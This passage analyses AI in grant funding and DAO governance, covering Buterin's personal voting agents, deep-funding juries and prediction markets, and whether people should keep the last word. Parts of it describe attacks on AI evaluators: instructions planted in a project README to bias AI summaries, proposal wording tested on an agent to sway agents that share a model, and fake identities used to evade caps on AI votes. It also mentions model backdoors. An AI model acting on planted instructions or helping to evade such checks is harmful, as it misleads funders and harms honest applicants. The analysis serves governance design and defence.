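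Geraint Rees and James Wilsdon, who collected the figures, think AI has played a significant part but accept there may be other explanations. The wide range in the figures supports their caution, since applicants to both schemes could use the same tools. Wilsdon said in August 2026 that early data for the year suggested even faster growth, according to Times Higher Education's *New AI agents pose ‘existential threat’ to how grants are awarded*. Parker reports in *AI and the future of funding applications* that many grantmakers in the charity sector are also receiving more applications.

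The US National Institutes of Health has capped the number of proposals each researcher can submit in a year. 404 Media's *The NIH Is Capping Research Proposals Because It's Overwhelmed by AI Submissions* quotes the agency's complaint that some researchers had submitted large numbers of applications, some possibly written with AI. The agency can enforce a cap because it knows who its applicants are. In an online community that accepts applications from anonymous wallets, one person could get around a cap by applying from several wallets under fake names.

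Suppose one person adds fifty applications to the fund that already has fifty, using different names, and that all of them are written by AI and about as good as the rest. That person can expect to win five of the ten grants, or $50,000, and an honest applicant's chance falls from one in five to one in ten. The fund could charge for each application, but a $20 fee would hardly deter someone who can expect to win about $1,000 per application, and it might well deter a volunteer group.

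Rees and Wilsdon advise funders not to clamp down on AI-written applications, because a ban would probably be impossible to enforce. They suggest using AI to check whether an applicant's record fits the claims in the application. Such checks would make it harder to pass off fifty invented teams as real, but could also favour applicants with long records, as Rees and Wilsdon acknowledge.

AI can also invent supporters. Some allocators, such as the simulated voter built by Capponi and colleagues, consider forum discussion, so a hundred favourable comments from fake members could make a project look popular. An AI agent could also give each fake account its own donations and opinions to get past rules that flag accounts behaving alike. There is much less evidence that people are doing this than there is on applications. *Ethereum's Vitalik Buterin proposes AI 'stewards' to help reinvent DAO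 governance* (Rodrigues, 2026) describes generative AI flooding open forums but gives no figures.

### A personal agent for every voter

In February 2026, Buterin proposed that each DAO member have a personal AI agent, so that members could handle the volume of decisions themselves. The agent would be a language model that learns its owner's views from past messages and stated values. It would vote on routine matters and refer important or unclear ones to its owner.

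The agent would need to know a lot about its owner, and some votes involve confidential information such as job applications. Buterin therefore wants agents to process private data inside secure hardware, or through multi-party computation, in which several computers work on data that none of them can read in full. Members would use zero-knowledge proofs to show they are entitled to vote without revealing their wallet address or their choice. This would make bribery harder, because the briber could not check how the member voted.

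Buterin prefers this to putting a single AI in charge. According to Traders Union's *Vitalik Buterin outlines AI vision for decentralized governance*, he thinks a single AI would produce "slop" while AI is weak and be "doom-maximizing" when it is strong. A weak AI would make poor decisions for the whole community, and people might be unable to correct a strong one. Buterin also objects to human delegates, because members lose influence once they hand over their votes. Schneier on Security's *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* makes a similar case for using AI to empower individuals rather than automate a central authority's decisions.

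To manipulate the vote, an applicant would then have to win over many agents with different owners. But how much protection this provides depends on how different the agents actually are.

### Many agents, one model

Suppose 101 members each judge a proposal correctly 60% of the time. If they make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If they all use agents that make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 60% of the time, no more often than a single agent.

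Real agents would fall somewhere in between, because their owners have different values. Those values affect whether an agent favours old software or new. They have much less effect on whether it thinks a contractor's code works, so agents built on the same model may well give the same answer even if it is wrong.

An attacker could exploit the fact that many agents share a model. For example, a DAO might have 1,000 members with one vote each, of whom 60 cast their own votes, 500 use agents built on the same popular model, and 440 don't vote. A proposal with wording that sways 60% of the agents gets 300 of the 560 votes cast, and passes even if all 60 members who vote for themselves oppose it. The attacker can test the wording on a personal agent first. Having agents refer important matters to their owners may not help, because text that wins an agent's vote might also persuade it that the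 matter is routine. A fixed rule that sends every payment above a certain size to the owner would be harder to manipulate.

Whoever supplies the model also gains influence. Xia and colleagues warn that decisions could reflect the preferences of a few model operators. This could happen unintentionally, since an update that makes the model slightly more cautious about spending could lead it to reject dozens of grants. A supplier's influence would also be harder to see than that of a delegate with 42% of the votes, who is visible in the voting record, because it would be spread across hundreds of members' accounts. Xia and colleagues describe two related threats, collusion between agents and hidden backdoors in models, as "completely unexplored".

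Cryptography may eventually let members prove which model cast their votes. Xia and colleagues cite a system that can prove the output of a language model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. They consider this far too slow for agents that must respond in seconds, but many DAO votes stay open for days. However, the model is small by current standards, and proving that the right model ran does not show that it judged well.

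Secret voting is also a weaker defence against bribery when an AI agent casts the vote. A person can take a bribe and secretly vote the other way, but a briber who pays members to install a particular agent doesn't need to see their votes, because the agent will vote as programmed.

People may also rely on these agents too much. Xia and colleagues describe experiments by Campbell and colleagues in which voters could delegate to better-informed people. The voters delegated two to three times as often as theory predicted they should, and the groups did worse than when everyone voted. Delegating to an AI may work out differently, but it takes even less effort than delegating to a person.

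### Giving the vote back or capping the machines

BeTrueCore's *Vitalik Buterin proposes that AI votes for us* accepts Buterin's account of the problem but rejects his solution. In Buterin's plan, AI interprets what members value, while BeTrueCore wants members to express it themselves. Under its proposal, AI would have read-only access, and encryption would hide individual choices and the running totals until the result is announced, so that voters can't follow the majority.

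The objection has merit, because an agent trained on past messages can't account for how reading the proposal might have changed its owner's mind. One reply is that most members don't read proposals. BeTrueCore's still-theoretical design asks participants for seven decisions a day and up to one or two hours of their time, which is a lot to ask in DAOs where about 6% of members vote. But an agent's vote doesn't show that its owner took part. If every absent member installed an agent and forgot about it, turnout would reach 100% without anyone paying more attention.

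The two ideas can coexist, and BeTrueCore presents its system as an additional layer for occasions that need a human signal. A community could also let agents vote but limit their combined power. Xia and colleagues state such a limit as

A ≤ τ × T

Here A is the voting power of all AI agents combined, T is the voting power of all participants, and τ is a fraction the community chooses. No DAO currently enforces such a fraction.

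When turnout is low, the effect depends on what T includes. Suppose τ is 30% in the DAO with 1,000 members. If T includes members who don't vote, the agents can cast 300 votes. Only 60 people vote in person, so the agents hold 83% of the votes cast. If T includes only votes cast, the 500 agents share about 26 votes, or a twentieth of a vote each. Members would then have a strong reason to pass off their agents' votes as their own.

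A limit on AI voters would be easy to evade. Xia and colleagues point out that enforcing it requires a reliable way to tell AI voters from human ones, which depends on preventing anyone from holding multiple identities, and no current standard guarantees that. Even perfect identity checks would not stop a member from asking an AI how to vote and then casting that vote themselves.

Bennett and colleagues suggest combining quadratic voting with other safeguards, such as a quorum of people with verified identities. A DAO could apply the same idea to agents by requiring, say, forty verified members to approve a large payment in person. The attacker with 300 captured votes would also have to persuade forty of the sixty people who read proposals. But if only thirty of them turn up, no large payment can pass, however good the project.

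## Can a market of competing models, checked by a human jury, replace the single AI?

Personal agents would spread a community's decisions over many machines, but most may run the same model. Buterin also proposed an open market in which anyone can enter a model, and a human jury checks a small sample of the answers to find out which models deserve trust. Deep funding, the best-developed version, has been running since late 2024, and its organisers and contestants have published a good deal about its successes and failures.

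### Four conditions for a lasting rule

In February 2025 Buterin argued against putting a single AI in charge of any institution that is meant to last. People who distrust each other may have to depend on such an institution for years, and they will accept decisions they dislike only if they trust its rules. Buterin wanted those rules to be neutral, with no particular people or results written into them, and open, so that anyone can read them and check the outcome. He also wanted them to be simple and to change rarely.

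A single AI meets none of the four. Training gives a language model preferences that nobody chose or can fully list, such as the liking for model-written prose that Laurito and colleagues found. The fund can't safely publish the model, since applicants could practise attacks on their own copy. A model with billions of internal numbers isn't simple. It isn't stable either, since a fund that wants good scores will replace it whenever a better one comes out.

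The quadratic funding formula does much better, because it fits on one line and a donor can recompute every match. But most committees would fail Buterin's conditions too. Their members have favourites, argue in private and change from year to year. The argument is therefore stronger against replacing a formula with an AI than against replacing a committee with one. It also matters less for a single round of $100,000 than for a fund that needs strangers to trust it for decades.

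Buterin proposes fixed, simple rules that cover only how to score competing answers and leave the AI outside them. The models that produce the answers can be secret, complicated or biased, and their owners can replace them every week, because the community has not committed to any of them. If an applicant plants an instruction that fools one model, that model's owner stands to lose money and so has a reason to look for the trick.

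### Betting on the answer

Buterin calls this approach info finance. The designer starts with a question somebody needs answered and builds a market that pays people for answering it well. Prediction markets are a familiar example. If a token pays $1 when an event happens and nothing otherwise, a price of 70 cents means traders put the chance at about 70%. Anyone with good reason to think the chance is 90% can profit by buying, which pushes the price up.

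Futarchy, which the economist Robin Hanson proposed in 2000, uses such markets to make decisions. Members vote on a measure of success, and traders bet on the measure's value if a proposal passes and if it fails. Suppose a DAO wants more users, and traders expect 12,000 if it funds a project and 10,000 if it doesn't. The DAO then funds the project, and the market cancels the bets that assumed it wouldn't.

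Betting on measured results suits a few large decisions. A $10,000 grant to one of fifty projects may have an effect too small to separate from everything else that happened that year. Deep funding has people bet on what a jury would say about a project instead. A jury can judge things that are hard to measure, but if the jurors share a mistaken belief, the market will reward people for predicting it.

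### A few careful answers and a complete list

The general method is distilled human judgement. A jury carefully answers a few questions, and the community settles the rest using the set of AI answers that best fits the jury's. When the question is how to divide money, each juror sees two projects and says which has contributed more, and how many times more. Contestants submit a weight for every project, with the weights adding up to 1. They can use AI, statistics or their own opinions.

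The organisers then compare each list with the jurors' answers. If a juror says that project A is worth r times as much as project B, and a list gives them weights w_A and w_B, the list's penalty is

penalty = (ln(w_A / w_B) − ln r)²

Suppose the juror rates two projects 4 to 1 and the ratio in the list is 2 to 1. The logarithms are 1.39 and 0.69, the difference is 0.69, and its square is about 0.48. A list with a ratio of 8 to 1 gets the same penalty because it is also wrong by a factor of two. A list with equal values for the projects is wrong by a factor of four, so its penalty is 1.92, four times as large.

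In Buterin's design, the community looks for the blend of lists that fits best, rather than adopting the single list with the lowest total penalty. The example below has two comparisons and two lists, and blends the lists by averaging their logarithms.

| Comparison | Juror | List A | List B | 75% A, 25% B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project 1 against project 2 | 4 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 8 to 1 | 2.8 to 1 |
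| Project 3 against project 4 | 2 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 8 to 1 | 2.8 to 1 |
| Total penalty | | 0.48 | 2.40 | 0.24 |

No other mixture of the two lists has a lower penalty. The community would divide its money according to the blended weights and give three quarters of the prize to list A's owner and a quarter to list B's. List B's owner still earns a share, even though list B has five times list A's penalty, because list B is too high on the comparison where list A is too low. A copy of list A wouldn't improve the blend, so whoever entered it could only take a share of what list A's owner would have earned.

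### From a project to the software it depends on

Deep funding applies this method to open-source software, where most projects are built on other people's work. Its supporters want to avoid dividing money too evenly. In *Deep Funding*, Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta complain that in one funding round a dashboard of Ethereum statistics received as much as Protocol Guild, which represents the developers of Ethereum's core software.

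The division takes three kinds of judgement. The first is each project's weight w, its share of the whole pool. The second is its originality o, the share of the credit that belongs to its own developers. The third is the weight d of each dependency, meaning each piece of outside software that the project uses. A dependency receives

payment = pool × w × (1 − o) × d

The organisers give an example in *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*, their progress report on a $350,000 round that was part of Gitcoin's 24th. A project with a weight of 0.1 is due $35,000. If its originality is 80%, it keeps $28,000 and passes $7,000 to its dependencies. A dependency with a fifth of that project's dependency weight would get $1,400. A weight of 0.1 is high for this round. The leading project at the time, the programming tool Foundry, had only 3.3%, or $11,550 before it passed anything on.

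The round needs a weight and an originality score for each of its 98 projects, plus a weight for each of 3,677 links to dependencies, which makes 3,873 numbers in all. When the organisers wrote their report, jurors had supplied about 490 answers, or one for every eight numbers. A panel of volunteers is unlikely to supply the rest, and this is the best argument for using models.

### How good are the jury's answers?

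Everything else depends on the jury. The main evidence about it comes from a trial that began in December 2024, and published counts of the jurors' comparisons differ. By the end of March 2025 there were 611, with 402 between main projects and 209 between dependencies. Allan Niemerg, who later rebuilt the jurors' tool, counts about 650 in *Lessons from Building Verdict*. The organisers give a total of 700, but they have published 628 and kept some in reserve, which probably explains the difference. A count of 407 covers only the comparisons that contestants could use for training and public scoring.

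Jurors agreed more often when the choice was easier. On 28 pairs of dependencies that exactly two jurors had compared, both picked the same one 89% of the time. Such a pair could include a vital piece of cryptography and a minor utility. The main projects are much closer in importance, and on 60 pairs of those, the two jurors agreed 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Agreement of 63% is roughly what would result if each juror independently picked the more widely favoured project three times out of four. Jurors who took longer over a comparison did not give noticeably different answers, though the only record of their time is the gap between votes.

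The jurors were worse at saying how many times better a project was. Niemerg reports that the median answer was 5, but that the list that best reconciles all the answers implies a median ratio of only 1.8. One juror rated Solidity, the main language for Ethereum programs, as 999 times more valuable than Remix, a program for writing them. Once the organisers had reconciled that answer with all the others, Solidity was due about 25% of the money. The juror may not have intended this, because the tool didn't show how an answer would affect the result.

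The squared penalty gives such answers a lot of influence. If a list puts the ratio at 2 to 1 and the juror puts it at 999 to 1, the penalty is 38.6, about the same as eighty ordinary misses with a penalty of 0.48 each. In an analysis posted in *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding*, removing one juror's 17 comparisons, 4.2% of the data, changed the projects' scores by 33.5% on average. Removing the next most influential juror's comparisons changed them by about 5%.

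No list of weights, whether from a human or a machine, could have matched the jury's answers closely. In *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding*, a contestant called duemelin used a computer to find the 45 weights that best fit 374 of the comparisons. The average penalty was still 4.22, which corresponds to a miss by a factor of nearly eight. A few extreme answers account for some of this error.

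The organisers have since adopted Huber loss for the market, which squares small misses but lets the penalty for large ones grow only in proportion to the miss. If the switch comes where the logarithms differ by 1, the answer of 999 counts as much as about 24 ordinary misses, down from 80. But the choice of rule also has a large effect on funding. David Gasquez, a prominent contestant, writes in the notes *Deep Funding* that the collection of Ethereum's technical standards received 30% in the pilot under Huber loss, more than jurors thought reasonable. Duemelin's list, fitted to part of the data with the squared penalty, gave it 17%. In a $350,000 round, the difference would be about $45,000.

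Asking only which project is better would eliminate the 999s. The organisers rejected this option because it tends to make the shares more equal. When shares are nearly equal, a team can gain by splitting its software into several projects and collecting a share for each.

### Jurors who see the AI's suggestion first

Niemerg launched the new tool, Verdict, in December 2025, and Buterin publicised it. About fifty people logged in and roughly twenty finished. Niemerg concludes that the main obstacle was motivation rather than the tool's design, and recommends withholding money from a project until someone connected with it has completed an evaluation. This would bring in jurors who know the software, but they would be judging their competitors, and a rule against comparing their own projects would not stop them from marking down rivals.

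Verdict makes the work easier by showing an AI-written summary of each project, which jurors liked very much. It also shows which project an AI model would choose, by what multiple, and why. The AI bases its choices on a list of weights by Gasquez, and Niemerg instructed it to disagree with that list less than 10% of the time. The summaries also reflect the list, because the model that wrote them knew each project's rank.

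Gasquez was also competing to predict the jury. If jurors lean towards the machine's suggestion, as people often do, their answers will move towards Gasquez's list and make it look more accurate. Niemerg invited other contestants to supply models, but none had done so. Jurors' opinions would be more independent, and so more useful, if Verdict recorded them before showing the suggestion. The organisers could also hide the suggestion from half the jurors, chosen at random, and measure how much it changes their answers.

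For dependencies, the AI's influence is greater. Maintainers see a table of their project's dependencies with the AI's weights already filled in, and they correct the ones they think are wrong. A project may have seventy dependencies, but maintainers typically changed between four and seven entries. Some corrections drew on knowledge the AI lacked. For example, one maintainer gave a dependency more weight because it would matter for planned changes to Ethereum.

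Anas, a contestant, reasoned in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding* that most jurors would edit only a few values, and so treated the pre-filled weights as the best available guide to the jury. Another contestant in the same thread trained a model on 45 pieces of information about each dependency. The dependency's rank in the pre-filled list alone accounted for 60% of the model's predictive gain. Here, a contest meant to reward people for predicting human judgement largely rewarded them for predicting the weights an AI had pre-filled.

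Applicants could also influence the jury through the summaries. Niemerg's pipeline reads each project's README, the introductory page that its developers write. An instruction planted there could make the summary more flattering, and every juror who compared that project would see that summary.

### What the contests rewarded

About thirty entries competed in the trial, and the organisers used only the winning one to divide funds among the projects. They scored the final result on comparisons that contestants had never seen. This worked as intended in at least one case. The contestant kwachunling was in the top ten on the public leaderboard but earned no points on the hidden data, and acknowledged that the model had learned quirks of the public answers.

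Other parts of the contest were less orderly. The organisers promised in the rules to split each juror's answers in fixed proportions between training and testing. One team found a juror with eight answers in one set and two in the other, and another juror whose answers were split about evenly. The team didn't allege cheating, but with so little data the split could decide who won, and contestants couldn't check how the organisers had made it. Another team experimented with dummy accounts, which let one contestant make extra attempts and learn from the scores.

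The contest for the $350,000 round, in spring 2026, showed how much contestants could learn from a leaderboard alone. One of them, bobsloki, submitted three lists of originality scores. The first used a language model's opinion of each project and missed the jury's scores by 0.180 on average. For the second, bobsloki used earlier leaderboard scores to work out which way to adjust the list to reduce the error, and it missed by only 0.031. The third, an even blend of the two, missed by 0.097. The leaderboard method uses almost no information about software and is similar to an applicant testing two hundred versions of a planted sentence and submitting the best.

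Shortly before the contest was due to close, the organisers extended the deadline and published the hidden evaluation data. James, a contestant who had led part of the contest for several days, said that anyone could now get a perfect score. Contestants expected the final result to depend on new jury answers, in which case copying the published ones won't help. Even so, the late changes count against the claim that such a market can run on rules that rarely change.

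With so few answers to learn from, contestants also reached opposite conclusions. PageRank, made famous by Google, rates a project highly if other important projects depend on it. Momin found it the best single predictor of the jury's weights. In a later post in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*, Anas found that the jury tended to give slightly lower weights to projects with high PageRank, and stopped using the method.

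The contest to forecast Gitcoin's 23rd round, which had about $1.5 million to divide in spring 2025, had a clearer target. Contestants had 36 hours, and eleven sent valid entries. Gitcoin reports that the best entry, by Gasquez, had an error of 0.016, compared with about 0.04 for random guesses and 0.034 for the worst entry. Random guesses are easy to beat, so a fairer comparison would be a list that repeated each project's share from the previous round. The leading models relied heavily on how many donors each project had attracted before and how much each donor had given.

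Gitcoin suggests that such a forecast could serve as a fallback if fake donors corrupt a round. An attacker could then spend money on fake accounts and gain nothing. This is sensible if the organisers choose the fallback list before they see the result. Gitcoin also suggests that decision makers could pick whichever list best matches their preferences, which would let them choose the winners by choosing the list. Live Bitcoin News notes that Gitcoin has not settled how to stop organisers from favouring lists by people they know.

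### Does manipulation pay the honest traders?

For the $350,000 round, the organisers replaced the contest's prizes with a prediction market, although a contest still runs alongside it. Yeung and colleagues give several reasons. Traders can bet on the few projects they understand instead of weighing all of them. Entering the same model many times brings no advantage when every bet costs money. People who submit bad predictions also lose money in a market, which they don't in a contest. At least two write-ups in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding* describe elaborate software whose predictions came from scrambling the letters of each project's name, which amounts to random guessing.

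The organisers claim that manipulation makes the market stronger. In their example, a project's true originality is 80%, but the project wants to keep all its money. It buys "UP" tokens, which pay more the higher the jury's score, until the market price implies 100% originality. The jury then scores it at 80%, so each token pays 80 cents. The project loses up to 20 cents a token, and the traders who bet against it collect the money.

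This leaves out the grant. If the project has a weight of 0.1, keeping everything is worth an extra $7,000. Suppose other traders sell it 5,000 tokens at an average of 90 cents before the price reaches $1. The project pays $4,500 and gets back $4,000, so it loses $500 in the market but gains $7,000 from the fund. At a loss of ten cents a token, the attack becomes unprofitable only when others have sold it more than 70,000 tokens. When the organisers wrote their report, traders had placed $1,500 on a market that was to allocate $350,000.

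The attack may cost even less than that. In the design by Yeung and colleagues, originality bets count only for the projects that the jury evaluates, and traders in effect get their stakes back on the others. If the jury never evaluates the project, the manipulator loses nothing on those bets and keeps the larger grant. An evaluation can replace the market's score with the jury's, so the deterrent depends on how likely an evaluation is.

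Traders also have little incentive to bet against an inflated weight. A project that pushes its weight from 1% to 3% gains $7,000 before dependencies. The weights of all 98 projects add up to 1, so an honest trader can buy a full set of tokens, one per project, for $1, sell the overpriced token for 3 cents and keep the rest, which will pay 99 cents. That earns 2 cents on 97 cents, or about 2%, and the money stays locked up until the jury reports unless the trader can find buyers for the other 97 tokens. Gasquez warns that a manipulator who waits until the last hour may face no opposition. The fund could counter that by paying according to the average price over the final month.

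More money in the market would help, but someone has to supply it. The organisers put in about $44,000 in the trial so that traders would always have someone to trade with, and got back about $38,000. Of ten model builders who received a subsidy to trade, five made a profit and three a small loss. The organisers call this good news, but the roughly $6,000 they lost paid for at least part of the profits, so this doesn't show that honest traders earn money from manipulators. They also admit that the amount they supply distorts the result. If they put in too much, trades hardly move the prices, and if they put in too little, prices swing wildly.

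When hardly anyone trades, the final weights stay close to the starting weights. The winning model from the trial produced the starting weights for the 98 projects. It also chose 80 of the 201 newly proposed projects, and people then cut those 80 to 53. A market with $1,500 in trades could therefore leave most of the allocation to one model, which Buterin wanted to avoid. Traders might still improve on the model's weights, but early evidence is discouraging. Momin compared the market's originality prices with the jury scores that were public, found large differences, and gave the prices very little weight.

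### Bribed jurors and the committee behind them

Gitcoin says that even if projects bribe their communities to support them, traders can profit by betting that the jury will disagree. Bribing jurors removes that protection. A project that buys its own tokens and then pays jurors to rate it highly profits from both the larger grant and the tokens, while the honest traders who bet against it lose money.

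Bribery could be cheap because each weight depends on so few answers. The roughly 200 comparisons between main projects covered each project about four times. Two friendly jurors could supply half of a project's comparisons, and the trial shows how much a single extreme answer can affect a weight. The organisers can make bribery harder by keeping jurors' identities secret until trading ends.

Yeung and colleagues hope that secrecy will also improve the prices. A trader who knows that jurors tend to overrate a project by an amount b will bet on its true value plus b, but a trader who doesn't know who the jurors are can't estimate b and will bet on the true value. This could work for one juror's personal quirks, but it won't work for a bias that most jurors share, because traders can learn that from earlier answers. Contestants have already concluded that the jury favours the programs that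 run Ethereum and that its originality scores average about 0.77.

Anyone with an ENS name, a readable name for a blockchain address, can now act as a juror. One person can register several names, so a project could supply its own jurors. To prevent this, a committee of three reads the jurors' comparisons and accepts only those supported by strong reasons. One member is an operator of the round, and the other two come from the Dev Tools Guild, whose projects are among those competing for the money. The committee can add members by a vote of two to one.

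The organisers describe the committee as a stopgap, say openly that it holds significant power, and have asked for advice on its design. Nothing suggests that it has misused its position. But if removing one juror's 17 answers can change the scores by a third, the committee's three members can change them just as much by choosing which answers count. The operator can also override the market if manipulation is suspected. The organisers added their own software to the list of projects that could receive money.

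By Buterin's conditions, the round still improves on a single AI in one important way, because the organisers plan to publish the evaluations when it ends and anyone will then be able to recalculate the weights. If they also publish the rejected answers and the committee's reasons, outsiders can check whether the committee's choices helped particular projects. The round does worse on simplicity, because it has three linked markets, and on stability, because its rules changed while it was under way.

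### A slow round and a smaller design

The $350,000 round has taken much longer than planned. Gitcoin's page for the round gave 15 December 2025 to 5 January 2026 as the period for dividing money among dependencies. The organisers later moved the end of the round to the close of Gitcoin's 25th round. The contest was due to finish on 19 May 2026 but continued past that date. A larger jury changed the scores in June, and contestants were still posting their methods after that. There appears to be no published final division of the money.

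Even a completed payout would not show whether the money went to better projects. Gasquez points out that deep funding has no agreed measure of success, and asks why the organisers don't pay projects directly according to the jury's comparisons. That is a fair question for the 45 projects in the trial. One of the experts who judged the write-ups endorsed a contestant's conclusion that fitting the jury's answers directly beat more sophisticated models when data was scarce. But the jury's answers can't cover all 3,677 links to dependencies, so something else has to estimate the rest. Another judge noted that a group of language models imitating jurors had ranked very highly without any training data, which suggests that models can do this.

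A small fund should probably do without both the market and the models. The organisers budgeted $25,000 for the contest platform alone, a quarter of what the fund with fifty applications has to give away. Ten jurors could instead make ten comparisons each, which would cover every application four times on average. At the trial's median of 2.8 minutes a comparison, that would take less than five hours in total. Jurors who didn't already know the projects would need far longer, because they would have to read about them.

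With 5,000 applications, a thousand comparisons would leave at least 3,000 applications that no juror had seen. The fund could run several models itself, hide half of the jury's answers from whoever adjusts the models, and use the blend of models that best predicts the hidden half. It would get much of the benefit of competing models without needing to attract traders. The jurors would have to answer before seeing any model's suggestion, and the fund would have to cap how much a single answer could change the allocation.

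## Should people have the last word even if the AI is accurate, and what does the law say?

The jurors in deep funding are there to keep the models accurate. If a model could match a careful jury every time, a community might reasonably ask why it should keep recruiting jurors. The practical reason is that people catch errors and manipulation that the model misses, but this reason weakens as the model makes fewer mistakes. A moral reason, based on what a community owes its applicants and members, would apply even if the model were almost never wrong.

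### The practical case weakens as the AI improves

A reviewer who can overrule the AI will fix some of its mistakes and spoil some of its good decisions. Suppose the AI gets a share e of its decisions wrong. The reviewer catches a share h of those errors, but also wrongly overturns a share f of the sound decisions. Review improves the results only if

e × h > (1 − e) × f

For example, take a reviewer who catches half the errors and wrongly overturns 3% of the sound decisions, out of 1,000 decisions in all.

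| AI's error rate | Errors fixed | Sound decisions spoiled | Effect of the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100 | 24 | 76 more correct decisions |
| 5% | 25 | 29 | 4 fewer |
| 1% | 5 | 30 | 25 fewer |

Real reviewers may do better or worse than this invented one, but any reviewer who sometimes changes a good decision to a bad one will do net harm once the AI is accurate enough.

Manipulation complicates the calculation because a trick that spreads among applicants can suddenly raise the error rate, and a fund that had dismissed its reviewers would have nobody to notice. This is a good reason to keep some people involved, but strong enough defences against manipulation could remove it. Anyone who thinks people should decide even then needs a different argument.

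### Reasons, responsibility and priorities

The moral argument runs as follows:

1. A fund owes reasons to the applicants it turns down.
2. Somebody must answer for the decision.
3. A community's priorities are its own to set.
4. An AI with the last word cannot meet these three demands.
5. So people should have the last word, however accurate the AI is.

The case for requiring reasons for every allocation decision is weaker than it looks, because some respectable methods give none. When residents vote on a neighbourhood budget, the backers of a losing project learn only that it got fewer votes. Most accept this because they accept the method and could vote themselves. An applicant to a fund that promises to judge merit has a stronger claim to reasons, since the fund said which qualities it would reward.

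A language model can give reasons for every score, but they may not be the reasons that produced it. For example, a model might mark an application down for its plain prose but cite a weak budget. Committee members do this too, such as when they dislike an applicant but criticize the budget instead. The fund can at least test the model's explanation by correcting the budget and scoring the application again. It can't run the same test on a committee, because the members would remember their first discussion.

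*Slaying the Dragon* argues that AI decisions are opaque and that nobody can attribute them to an accountable person or organisation. An AI system can't resign, repay the money or lose an election. But people already answer for methods they don't carry out by hand, as a treasurer answers for a spreadsheet. Similarly, a board can answer for an AI system's awards if it chose the model, wrote its instructions and can reverse the awards. The board can't pass this duty to someone without the power to act on it. A volunteer who must approve 500 scores in an afternoon will take the blame for bad awards they had no real control over.

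The demand for self-government is the hardest for an AI to meet. Members could vote on the goals and leave the rest to the AI, as Owocki proposes, but goals rarely settle close cases. Suppose members vote to support culture and open-source software, and a choir and a security tool tie for tenth place. Whoever breaks the tie decides how much culture matters compared with software. Accuracy doesn't help, because there is no right answer for the AI to find until the community decides.

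The AI could try to predict what members would choose, but members might change their minds while discussing the question, which is also an objection to letting personal agents vote. Human control may not give most members much say either. In a DAO where ten delegates hold nearly all the delegated votes, those ten would mostly have the last word.

The fourth step is therefore too strong, because the argument does not show that a person must read and decide every application. It does give members good grounds to insist on setting the goals, being able to replace the allocator, and having a named person answer any applicant who disputes a result.

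### How human panels decide

Defenders of automation can point out that committees often fail the same tests. In *Chance and Consensus in Peer Review*, Cole, Cole and Simon (1981) had new reviewers assess 150 proposals that the US National Science Foundation had already decided on, funding about half. The new reviewers would have reversed about a quarter of the decisions, compared with half for a coin toss, so whether a proposal was funded depended heavily on who reviewed it.

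Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) got a starker result in *Low Agreement among Reviewers Evaluating the Same NIH Grant Applications*. They had 43 reviewers assess 25 medical research applications. On average, two ratings of the same application were no more alike than ratings of two different applications. All 25 were good enough to eventually win funding, and the reviewers would surely have agreed more if some had been very weak. But a fund choosing between tenth and eleventh place is also comparing proposals of similar quality.

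A fund can make a panel more consistent by averaging more reviewers. If r is the correlation between two reviewers' scores, the correlation between the average scores of two separate panels of k reviewers is

R = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The table also gives the time needed for the fund with fifty applications, at twenty minutes per application for each reviewer.

| Reviewers per application | R if r = 0.1 | R if r = 0.3 | Total reading time |
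|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 17 hours |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 50 hours |
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 167 hours |

A language model can come close to perfect consistency at almost no cost. Applicants may value that predictability, but any bias the model has toward polished prose will affect every application in the same direction. Averaging the scores of ten reviewers reduces the effect of their individual biases, but not of a bias they all share.

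Human panels share prejudices. Wennerås and Wold (1997), in *Nepotism and Sexism in Peer-Review*, analysed applications to the Swedish Medical Research Council. A woman had to be about two and a half times as productive as the average man to get the same score for competence. Applicants with ties to a committee member also scored higher, although that member took no part in scoring them. The data are three decades old and come from one council, but they show that a rule against judging one's own friends may not prevent favouritism.

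Privacy may make favouritism easier. *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020) cites an experiment in which people chose between giving resources to their group and keeping them. They gave the group 75% when the decision was public and 30% when it was private. Many grant panels meet in private and, like DAO voters, they don't always explain their decisions. An AI that publishes its scores and criteria could be easier to hold to account than such a panel, if someone has the power to act on complaints.

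### Whose decisions people accept

Min Kyung Lee and Su Baykal studied in 2017 whether people accept a division made by an algorithm. They used Spliddit, a website that divides goods, rent or chores according to mathematical definitions of fairness. *Epistemic vs. Counterfactual Fairness in Allocation of Resources* (2022) reports that participants faulted the algorithm's division about a third of the time and preferred the result of a group discussion. Lee and Baykal attributed this to the algorithm leaving out each person's part in the decision, the balance of power in the group, and altruism. For example, someone may be happy to give a friend the best item, but a program that assumes everyone wants the most for themselves won't suggest it.

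In a later experiment, Lee and other colleagues let people change the algorithm's division. Spliddit's divisions were envy-free up to one good, meaning that nobody would prefer another person's share once one item was removed from it. Explaining this standard did not by itself make people think the division was fairer, and showing how the algorithm had reached the division had mixed effects. Letting people adjust the division, alone or in a group, did make it seem fairer to them. Some participants came to see that no perfect division existed.

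These were small groups dividing a few things among themselves. Fifty applicants who have never met can't settle by discussion how to divide $100,000, and each would have a strong interest in adjusting the result. In another study, Lee also found that trust depends on the kind of decision. People considered algorithms and human managers about equally fair at assigning work, but trusted algorithms less than managers to judge people. A grant fund does both kinds of task, since it must judge the applicants before it divides the money.

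People's answers also depend on whether they won. *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* found that participants rated an algorithm as fairer when it decided in their favour, and that this affected their ratings more than learning that the algorithm was strongly biased against particular groups. A fund that surveys its applicants should therefore report the answers of winners and losers separately, because high satisfaction among the ten winners tells the fund little about whether the other forty accept the method.

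### A rule built by the people it affects

412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, collects surplus food and sends each donation to an organisation that can use it. Staff used to choose the recipient case by case. In a project called WeBuildAI, published in 2019, Lee and colleagues worked with donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff to build an algorithm for the task.

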